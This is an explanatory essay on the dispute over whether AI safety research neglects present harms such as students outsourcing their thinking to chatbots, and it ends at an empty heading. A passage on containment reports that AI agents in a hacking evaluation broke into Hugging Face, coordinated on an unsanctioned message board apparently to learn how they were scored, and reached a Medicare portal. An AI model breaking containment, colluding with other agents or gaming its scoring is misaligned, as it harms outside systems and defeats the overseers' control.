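# Does AI safety research neglect present harms to learning, children and daily life?

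## What the dispute is about

AI safety is a research field that studies how AI systems might behave dangerously or escape human control. It developed with a focus on catastrophes, including human extinction. Critics object that AI already harms people in more ordinary ways, and that safety researchers spend too little time on these harms. Many of the critics come from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. The two groups have argued prominently since 2023, and in September 2026 the argument reached a far larger audience. By then the critics, who had earlier cited biased algorithms and exploited workers, were also citing students who let chatbots do their thinking.

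### September 2026

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives". He complained that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure of competition, because researchers who see the hazards carry on, expecting a rival to move faster if they stop. He did not say that the safety work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

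Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He was talking about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

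The number is a personal estimate, and it was hardly new among researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Coxon's post brought the estimate to a new audience, with over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026), who cites the poll in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, warns that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

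Franzen himself, a technology journalist, worried more about people using AI to hurt other people. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, rejected the extinction scenario but thought that fear of it might help the movement against the big technology companies. Richard Seymour treated the warnings as advertising in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Leigh Phillips disagreed in the same magazine a day later, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Coxon fits the advertising theory poorly. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though one departure proves little about the executives who stayed.

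Branko Marcetic joined the dispute on 24 September with *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), also in Jacobin. He agreed that the danger of a future superintelligence is worth worrying about, but called the debate largely beside the point because AI is "doing immense harm" long before it approaches superintelligence. His examples start with war and move on to college students, who he says now outsource "their very thinking" and graduate without learning their subjects.

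### The terms

Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mostly on the safety side, thinks AI safety and AI ethics differ largely in emphasis. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he writes that safety researchers focus on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethicists focus on present technology. People on both sides object to the usual labels. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it singles out. They also think "near-term" can sound belittling. Häggström would drop "long-term" as well, because many forecasters now expect the decisive breakthrough in less than ten years.

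Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. By this definition, an existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive. Present harms are the damage that today's AI systems do to people, such as lost learning, emotional dependence on a chatbot, or discrimination by an automated hiring system.

Education outsourcing means that students give AI the work they should have learned from. Not all use of AI for school counts, since a student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes her own still does the exercise, while one who hands in the chatbot's answer does not. Outsourcing also differs from cheating, because a teacher may permit it. *AI and Critical Thinking*, an article in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), observes that students who cheated used to do some mental work,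 even if they only stitched together search results, unless they bought the paper or hired someone to write it.

Marcetic also uses the phrase "cognitive surrender", which he credits to researchers at MIT, for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, with little or no checking. The National Education Policy Center quotes a research paper that describes this as a shift in "the locus of control", in which people treat the AI's fluent, confident output as authoritative and scrutinise it less. This can happen to an office worker as easily as to a student. A student who outsources an essay but checks every line has not surrendered in this sense.

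### How the two sides formed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he explained why he ranks it above other problems. He judges the seriousness of a risk by how many people it affects, how badly, and how probably, and an existential catastrophe would affect every later generation too. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, Bostrom calculates that there would be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. The argument counts possible future lives as much as present ones, which Bostrom states as a simplifying assumption.

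Such reasoning supplied a motive for safety research but no experiments to run. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the technical programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues. It is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. They picked out five problems:

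- negative side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people cannot check all its work;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing harm;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning reliable behaviour in conditions that differ from the training data.

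Education outsourcing fits badly into this scheme. A chatbot that writes a good essay on request has done what its user, and quite possibly its designers, wanted. The harm is in what the student fails to learn, so a researcher looking for malfunctions will not find one. The agenda also had trouble with real deployments in other areas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases and identifies aspects of each case that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

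Open conflict broke out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models.

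Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the letter's concerns to longtermism, an outlook that gives great moral weight to the far future. They called it "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, listing these harms as exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four co-authors, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

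Gebru and colleagues overstated one criticism when they wrote that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs. They had also called for watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues said they supported, and for liability when AI causes harm. Neither side raised schooling or children.

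The exchange repeated itself over the following months. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by urging people to attend to the "problems of today". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre also called it crucial to address the harms people already feel, a line that critics seldom mention. But the statement itself, which is what circulated worldwide, has no such line.

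The scientific journal Nature replied in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, and that this competition suits technology firms because it brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They wanted people to discuss biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation and surveillance by facial recognition instead. In July Price and Connelly (2023) responded with *Nature and the Machines*, which describes the critics as wanting to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. In August Brauner and Chan (2023) tried to end the dispute, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking catastrophe seriously is no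 reason to stop talking about present harms.

### From bias and labour to learning

For at least another year the critics' lists stayed much the same. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (April 2024) names AI's factual errors, the displacement of creative workers, misinformation, loss of privacy and algorithmic bias as the threats that doomsayers push aside. Häggström's June 2024 summary of AI ethics lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use. Bristow and colleagues mention inequality, bias, the mistreatment of workers and the environment in their September 2024 version. None of the three lists includes lost learning, although students were already using ChatGPT by then.

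Concern about these harms appears in commentary from late 2025. A writer in Fortune (2025) described children as learning "to outsource cognition itself", and compared the change with what social media had done to friendship. In March 2026, *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome*, in EDUCAUSE Review, reported on students who find writing without AI exhausting, including one who said it made them feel "stupid". Universities were also changing their rules. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to end 133 years of unsupervised examinations, as Hendrick recounts in *The Death of the University Degree*.

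By the summer of 2026, the worry about learning had merged with the older dispute. *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Liu, 2026), a student essay from June, gives the loss of independent thought the role that safety researchers give to runaway AI. Marcetic argued something similar three months later, when the public had just heard about the risk of extinction. These are essays and opinion pieces, so they show when commentators took up the subject. Students had encountered it earlier, but how much earlier is unknown.

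### Five claims

Critics tend to make their case all at once. It contains five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Safety researchers do little work on present harms. This is the neglect claim, and publication and funding records bear on it directly.
2. Talk of extinction takes public and political attention away from present harms. Survey experiments can test this on individual readers, though they are less informative about legislatures and newsrooms.
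3. The extinction agenda takes money and talent from work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller treat talent, funding and attention together, as parts of one "Distraction Argument". They are worth separating, because a frightening news story may enlarge the total attention that AI receives while a grant-maker's budget stays fixed.
4. Harms to learning and to children are real and large. Classroom trials, data on what students do with AI, and reports of individual cases are the relevant evidence, and none of it depends on what safety researchers do.
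5. These harms deserve more weight than the safety field gives them. This is partly a moral judgement, and it turns on the probability of catastrophe, the value of future lives and how much good an extra researcher could do on either problem.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If safety researchers ignored schools but drew no press attention or funding away from them, the neglect claim would be true and the distraction claim false. Talk of extinction might even make people more worried about AI in classrooms. Large harms to children also wouldn't be enough to show that safety researchers should work on them, since education researchers and child psychologists may be better placed to do so. And if the damage to learning proves small, it would be accurate to say that the field is silent about it, but this would be a weak criticism.

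## The arguments and the replies

Critics have made the distraction claim mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and few of them spell out its premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out those premises and rejects most of them. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. His employer has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

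### The distraction claim

The reconstructed argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

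The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today. Together, the two premises imply that the talk does distract from addressing those harms, so anyone who disputes that conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it prompted both the investment and the worry. Some of the money could also pay for work on present problems.

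They give a similar answer about executives, who are prominent in AI policy debates but were also prominent in earlier debates, where tobacco and energy executives used their position to play down risks. Executives' existing wealth and power seem to explain their prominence better than talk of extinction does. Many academics and civil society figures also signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives.

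Defenders of safety research find limited evidence that companies frame AI risk in a way that draws attention from present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests it was trying to suppress talk of all harms. Politicians have also addressed present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

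Against the second premise, they argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Searches for AI ethics topics had held steady or grown, and funders had continued to support AI ethics organisations. They concede that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction in practice. For example, someone worried about present harms might want to remove bias and toxicity from training data, work that achieves nothing on certain views of existential risk.

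This reply works well against the claim that doom talk drives investment and executive power. It is less convincing elsewhere, partly because the argument's first premise joins four effects with an "and". The premise fails if any one of them is false, but a critic needs only one effect that is real and large. The rising search trend also doesn't show that the extinction debate left attention to present harms intact, because interest in those harms could have grown after ChatGPT but less than it would have without the debate. Survey experiments are better suited to testing this.

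Some critics have since described a different distraction, inside the companies themselves. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is worsening an ordinary security problem. These claims could be tested against records of how companies staff their security teams or why they withheld a model, but search trends and deepfake bills have no bearing on them.

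Many people on the safety side not only deny the distraction but say that worries about AI reinforce one another, because someone who learns one reason to fear AI is likely to become readier to believe the next. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the distraction has happened neither in individual opinion nor among the coalitions that lobby on policy. He says that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics camps have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

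He may well be right about worry, but in education the remedies for present and future harms differ. If every laboratory had agreed to the pause proposed in 2023, students would still have had GPT-4, which could already write their essays. Supervised examinations protect learning but don't help contain a superintelligence. Other remedies serve both purposes better, such as making companies liable for the damage their systems do, which both sides in 2023 could have supported. The complements reply is therefore strongest for harms that a developer causes by releasing a product carelessly, and weaker for harms that depend on how a student chooses to use a product that works.

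### The motive claim

A harsher accusation is that AI companies talk about extinction on purpose, to keep present harms out of view. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has argued about AI risk for years, treats this as one of three corporate conspiracy theories and calls all three "clearly false". The other two are that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful, and that they hope for regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy.

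Some prominent critics reject the simple version too. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. But he thinks this has worked so well that people in the industry now seem to believe the myth themselves. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the people giving the warnings believe them. He calls these people "ideologues" whom outsiders should not trust, and describes another cycle of marketing hype as a by-product. On this view, a company can profit from a warning without anyone having planned it.

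In *AI Safety, Explained*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the field's motive is ideological. Torres traces the field to a movement that hoped to re-engineer humanity into a new species and spread it through the universe. That project needed very powerful technologies, which might also destroy everyone. The obvious precaution was to ban them, but that would have meant giving up the utopia, so the movement's thinkers set out to build superintelligence safely. Torres concludes that "alignment", as the founders conceived it, means an AI that delivers their utopia, and that they would count a future without that utopia as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

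If this history is right, it could explain why the field paid little attention to schools, because lost learning would look small to someone planning a civilisation of trillions. But the history doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A person can fear being killed by a machine without wanting to become posthuman, and many who now sign the warnings have no visible connection to the movement.

Alexander argues against the idea of a plot by citing experts outside the companies, who he says are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even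 though this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

This shows that the companies did not invent the fear. It does not quite show that academics are "just as worried" as company staff, because the survey figures he quotes don't compare the two groups. One of his examples is also weaker than he suggests. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company just after saying that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak out, so Hinton has been independent only since he resigned. Neither Karpf nor Torres would be surprised by the former employees, since both think the belief is held by a community that extends well beyond any one company's staff.

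The second line of evidence is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who then had no job in technology, took part in a long private strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk of a superintelligence destroying humanity. Four years later, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast host that he feared competing laboratories would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. The 2013 discussion was not held to promote products, since it was private and took place years before the products launched in the 2020s.

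So Amodei was probably sincere. But Alexander's account of OpenAI also gives a reason to be cautious about corporate statements. A policy adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. People with both outlooks were running the same organisation. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for a decade while other people decide when it is useful to publicise it.

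The last line of evidence is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about distraction, arguing that a company that frightens the public about future AI is likely to bring on more regulation of present AI, which it would have little reason to want. Events in September 2026 provide some support. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from X after Jacob Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety. Much of the campaign came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. These accounts called fears about AI a "psyop", or a trick that served OpenAI and Anthropic. Evidently a good part of the industry would prefer the public not to be afraid.

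He chose the accounts because they were already promoting the message, so his data cannot show what share of scepticism comes from the industry. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. The campaign doesn't count against the regulatory version of the plot either. If strict rules would favour Anthropic and OpenAI, we should expect investors in their rivals to campaign against those rules.

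Alexander's evidence is good against the claim that marketers made up the fear of extinction. It is weaker against the claim that a company chooses which of its sincere concerns to publicize, which is the version that matters for schools. Showing that extinction talk serves to hide lost learning would require internal documents or a pattern of warnings following bad press about students. In any case, a company's reasons for issuing a warning don't affect whether the warning is true.

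### The claim that existential risk is speculation

Researchers can interview the victims of present harms, whereas extinction is a forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies three forecasts that people tend to make together: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will then transform the world within years, where electricity took decades. Each forecast includes a direction, a speed and a scale, so a person can accept the direction but doubt that the change will come so soon. None of the three includes AI killing anyone. To expect that, a person also has to believe that the systems would pursue goals at odds with human survival and that people would fail to stop them.

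The psychologist Steven Pinker is sceptical about most of this. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers debates a spectator sport. He accepts that AI has real dangers but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He first argues that the pessimists mistakenly imagine intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

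In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his case needs nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. He also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the simple arithmetic mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2023 he wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander adds that the models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and at forecasting, which is roughly what one would expect if ability were general.

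Pinker's record on the pace of progress is poor, and the criticism of it is fair, but his point about experiments still holds. Proving theorems doesn't require a laboratory, so a machine that can do it might still have to wait months for a biological experiment to finish. This matters because in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes a scenario from Alexander and his co-authors in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. The dispute is then about how much a very capable system could work out from existing data and how quickly it could gain access to laboratories, and predictions about arithmetic don't help much with either question.

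Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that also serves as a guide to the exchange. By her account, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but they disagree about whether people will stay in charge of the things AI depends on. Pinker sees AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves.

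Swoboda and colleagues also examine Pinker's older version of this argument. In 2019 he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simple: "don't build one". They agree that humanity will pass checkpoints at which it can intervene, but they put little trust in those that come after a superintelligence exists, because such a system might manipulate people or acquire resources on its own. The earlier checkpoints are more promising. The 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use one, so Pinker and the Future of Life Institute are fairly close on this point.

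Until the summer of 2026, critics could also dismiss AI escaping human control as science fiction. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. By late September, Korman had written about another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

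The Hugging Face case shows that a developer's containment can fail, and that agents can coordinate without permission and damage outsiders while pursuing a score. This is close to what safety researchers described in 2016 as reward hacking, so they had anticipated a real problem. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright and dislikes "sci-fi scenarios", accepts that AI is already hacking its way out of containment. He does not extend this to the supervirus that is supposed to come next.

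He is right to separate the two. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so their inclination to attack computer systems is less surprising than it would be in a homework assistant. Nothing in METR's finding about motive suggests that they wanted to survive, gain power or hurt anyone. Korman treats the Medicare breach as a mundane security problem, while a safety researcher may see an early, weak case of lost control. The facts fit both descriptions. They don't show how likely extinction is, but small-scale loss of control can no longer fairly be called "speculative".

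Branko Marcetic's examples in Jacobin also complicate the contrast between present harms and catastrophic risks. In one, which he takes from CNN, an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off, when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. Marcetic argues that AI was dangerous here because it was unreliable and people trusted it anyway. A war between two nuclear powers could kill a great many people without any superintelligence. We can't judge from a single near miss how often this happens, but the analyst's trust in the chatbot is the same cognitive surrender that critics worry about in students.

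### The neglect claim

The neglect claim could be true even if the distraction claim is false. Even if every headline about extinction leaves its readers just as worried about chatbots in schools, a safety researcher who spends this year studying deceptive models cannot spend it studying how students learn. People who cite the survey experiments as if they settled the whole dispute miss this.

Researchers who spend a year studying how AI affects homework can't spend that year on containing AI systems, and the reverse is also true. This tradeoff alone doesn't show that safety research has the wrong priorities. A critic also has to show that the extra year would do more good in education.

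The usual reply to the charge of neglect is that fields divide labour by skill, so AI safety researchers are no more at fault than oncologists who don't work on road accidents. A researcher trained to find deception inside a neural network would probably design a poor classroom trial, and universities already have departments full of people who design good ones. This reply holds for measuring what AI does to learning, but not for changing the assistant. Whether a chatbot hands over a finished essay or first asks the student for an attempt depends on how its developer trains it. Education researchers cannot retrain the model, and the people who know how to do so work in or near AI safety.

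In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue from within machine learning that safety research concentrates on harmful content, manipulation, and catastrophic risks in areas such as bioterrorism, and gives less emphasis to generative AI's medium- and long-term effects on society. Impaired learning is one of their six risks, and they add that students who rely on AI may lose their own voice as writers. The paper gives examples of safety research to illustrate the imbalance but does not count publications, so its evidence of neglect is limited.

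Its recommendations partly support the division of labour. Better unemployment insurance, retraining and fair payment for writers are jobs for governments, unions and lawyers. But the recommendations also include watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-written text, and tools that detect such text. Both need technical researchers. Hazra and colleagues explain that companies are unlikely to add watermarks voluntarily, because a company that does so may make its text seem less natural and lose customers to a rival that does not. Each therefore holds back, even if all would benefit from a common rule. Safety researchers describe the race to build more powerful models in much the same way.

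The paper also gives two replies to the objection that safety should deal only with catastrophe because the stakes are highest there. The first borrows a distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative risks, in which smaller damage to institutions builds up until they fail. Impaired learning could contribute to the second kind, but the paper does not estimate how likely this route to disaster is. The second, weaker reply cites Swoboda and colleagues in support of the view that human frailty makes long-term risk assessments unreliable, so that catastrophe cannot be the field's only concern. But Swoboda and colleagues considered frailty as a reason to spend less on scenarios of AI takeover, and found it unconvincing. They suggested that if leading experts disagree so widely about the danger, more drastic precautions might be needed.

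Some people close to the safety field also worry about education. *An immediate danger from AI*, a professor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss existential risk, names cheating as the most salient use of AI in education. The professor acknowledges higher-stakes dangers, such as terrorists making biological weapons, but focuses on what ordinary people do with an assistant that gives them what they want. Many students seem to want the credential more than the education.

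The essay doesn't settle how to judge these students. They may not value learning much, or they may value it but give in to temptation because their classmates are cheating and they fear for their job prospects. In the second case, they might welcome rules that removed the temptation. The difference matters for anyone designing an AI assistant. An assistant that does what such a student asks may be working against what she would want on reflection, and deciding whether to follow the request or the considered preference is a recognisable alignment problem. But if the student doesn't care about learning, understanding her wishes better won't help, and a teacher or parent has to decide whether to overrule her.

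Nicholas Carlini, who researches attacks on machine learning systems, wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in March 2025, during the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. Carlini (2025) lists students relying on language models "and so not learning" among the risks that are "definitely already happening". He regards present harms and extinction as points on one spectrum, separated by how capable the models are. He would like people worried about extinction to talk to the public about the nearer risks, and their critics to see extinction as an extension of the same worry.

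Carlini would start with the nearer risks because any AI able to kill everyone would first be able to do lesser damage. In his view, extinction is therefore less likely than the lesser harms and would come after them, and policies that deal with the early harms could be extended to the later ones. But a less likely outcome can still matter more if it is bad enough, so the ordering does not settle where a researcher should work. Some policies also seem easier to extend than others. Rules against AI-powered surveillance or cyberattacks might grow into controls on more dangerous systems, but it is harder to see how a university's essay policy could. Carlini mentions students only in passing. His numbered threats include phishing, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power, and none of them is about learning.

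He names two ways he could be wrong. AI might go from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, leaving society no time to learn from the early harms. Or there might be plenty of time, but people might get used to the damage while courts and legislatures fall behind. He thinks the first is unlikely and does not dismiss the second. The second is the greater concern for schools, because a university that has redesigned its courses around students who no longer write their own essays has less reason to ask what those students have stopped learning.

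## What safety researchers publish, and who pays for it

Two research teams have counted and sorted thousands of AI safety and AI ethics papers. Neither set out to test the neglect claim, but their data are relevant to it. Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined which risks the papers discuss. Both teams report a wide gap between the fields, though part of it comes from how they sorted the papers and authors. Work on students is hard to find in either field.

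### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. The researchers drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept any paper that matched at least one. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the ethics keywords matched 56% of the papers that should have been rejected, and the safety keywords matched 41%. The researchers therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

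The researchers then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. On this measure, 44.6% of the papers were safety, 45.9% were ethics and 9.5% were mixed. The researchers scored authors the same way, by adding up their papers.

The study treats "AI in education" as an ethics keyword, so a paper that uses the phrase can't count as pure safety, even if everyone who wrote it works at a safety organisation. The study can therefore show how closely the two groups work together, but not whether safety researchers publish on schools.

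The best-known result of Roytburg and Miller's study concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measured it as the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same field. After leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, they found that 83.1% of the remaining ties were within a field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

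It looks like a mistake for the overall rate to be higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic is sound. A tie between the fields counts once in the overall total, while it counts against each field's own rate. Suppose there were 277 ties within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between them:

- safety: 277 of 377 ties, or 73.5%;
- ethics: 214 of 314 ties, or 68.2%;
- overall: 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%.

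These invented numbers reproduce all three published percentages. The 83.1% is therefore compatible with a good deal of contact between the two groups, since more than a quarter of a safety researcher's ties are to ethics researchers, and nearly a third of an ethics researcher's ties are to safety researchers.

The sum only works if everyone in the network belongs to one of two groups, but Roytburg and Miller classify 51.0% of the 4,564 repeat authors as mixed, 27.0% as pure safety and 22.0% as pure ethics. They must have assigned the mixed authors to a side, presumably the one where each had published more. Their description of the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field suggests that they left the mixed authors out. But homophily would then be 100%, because a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and so can't have written one with a pure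 ethics author.

Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with 1,000 random networks of each of two kinds. For the first kind, they kept the ties but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the second, they kept each author's number of ties but changed whom the ties led to. Homophily was higher in the real network than in either kind of random network, with p-values far below 0.01, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

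But neither test accounts for the fact that authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two people have each published two papers, one of them together, half of each person's record is the same, so their labels will tend to agree whatever their field is like. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. The real network would probably still look more divided than expected by chance, but by a smaller margin.

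Among repeat authors, 51% are mixed. If each had written exactly two papers, picked at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed, and the random figure would be higher because some wrote more than two. So researchers do specialise, but many of those who keep publishing have worked on both sides. Some may count as mixed only because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation". But under a tenth of papers are mixed, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain why half of the repeat authors are.

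The remaining tests also support the idea of a schism less strongly than Roytburg and Miller suggest. They counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author ties. Such chains connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But the chains connected only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher.

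They also found that 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, and concluded that contact depends on a few brokers. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of this concentration seems to arise because some people have a great many co-authors, which has little to do with safety or ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the figure to zero, but it does the same in both kinds of random network.

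### What the papers discuss

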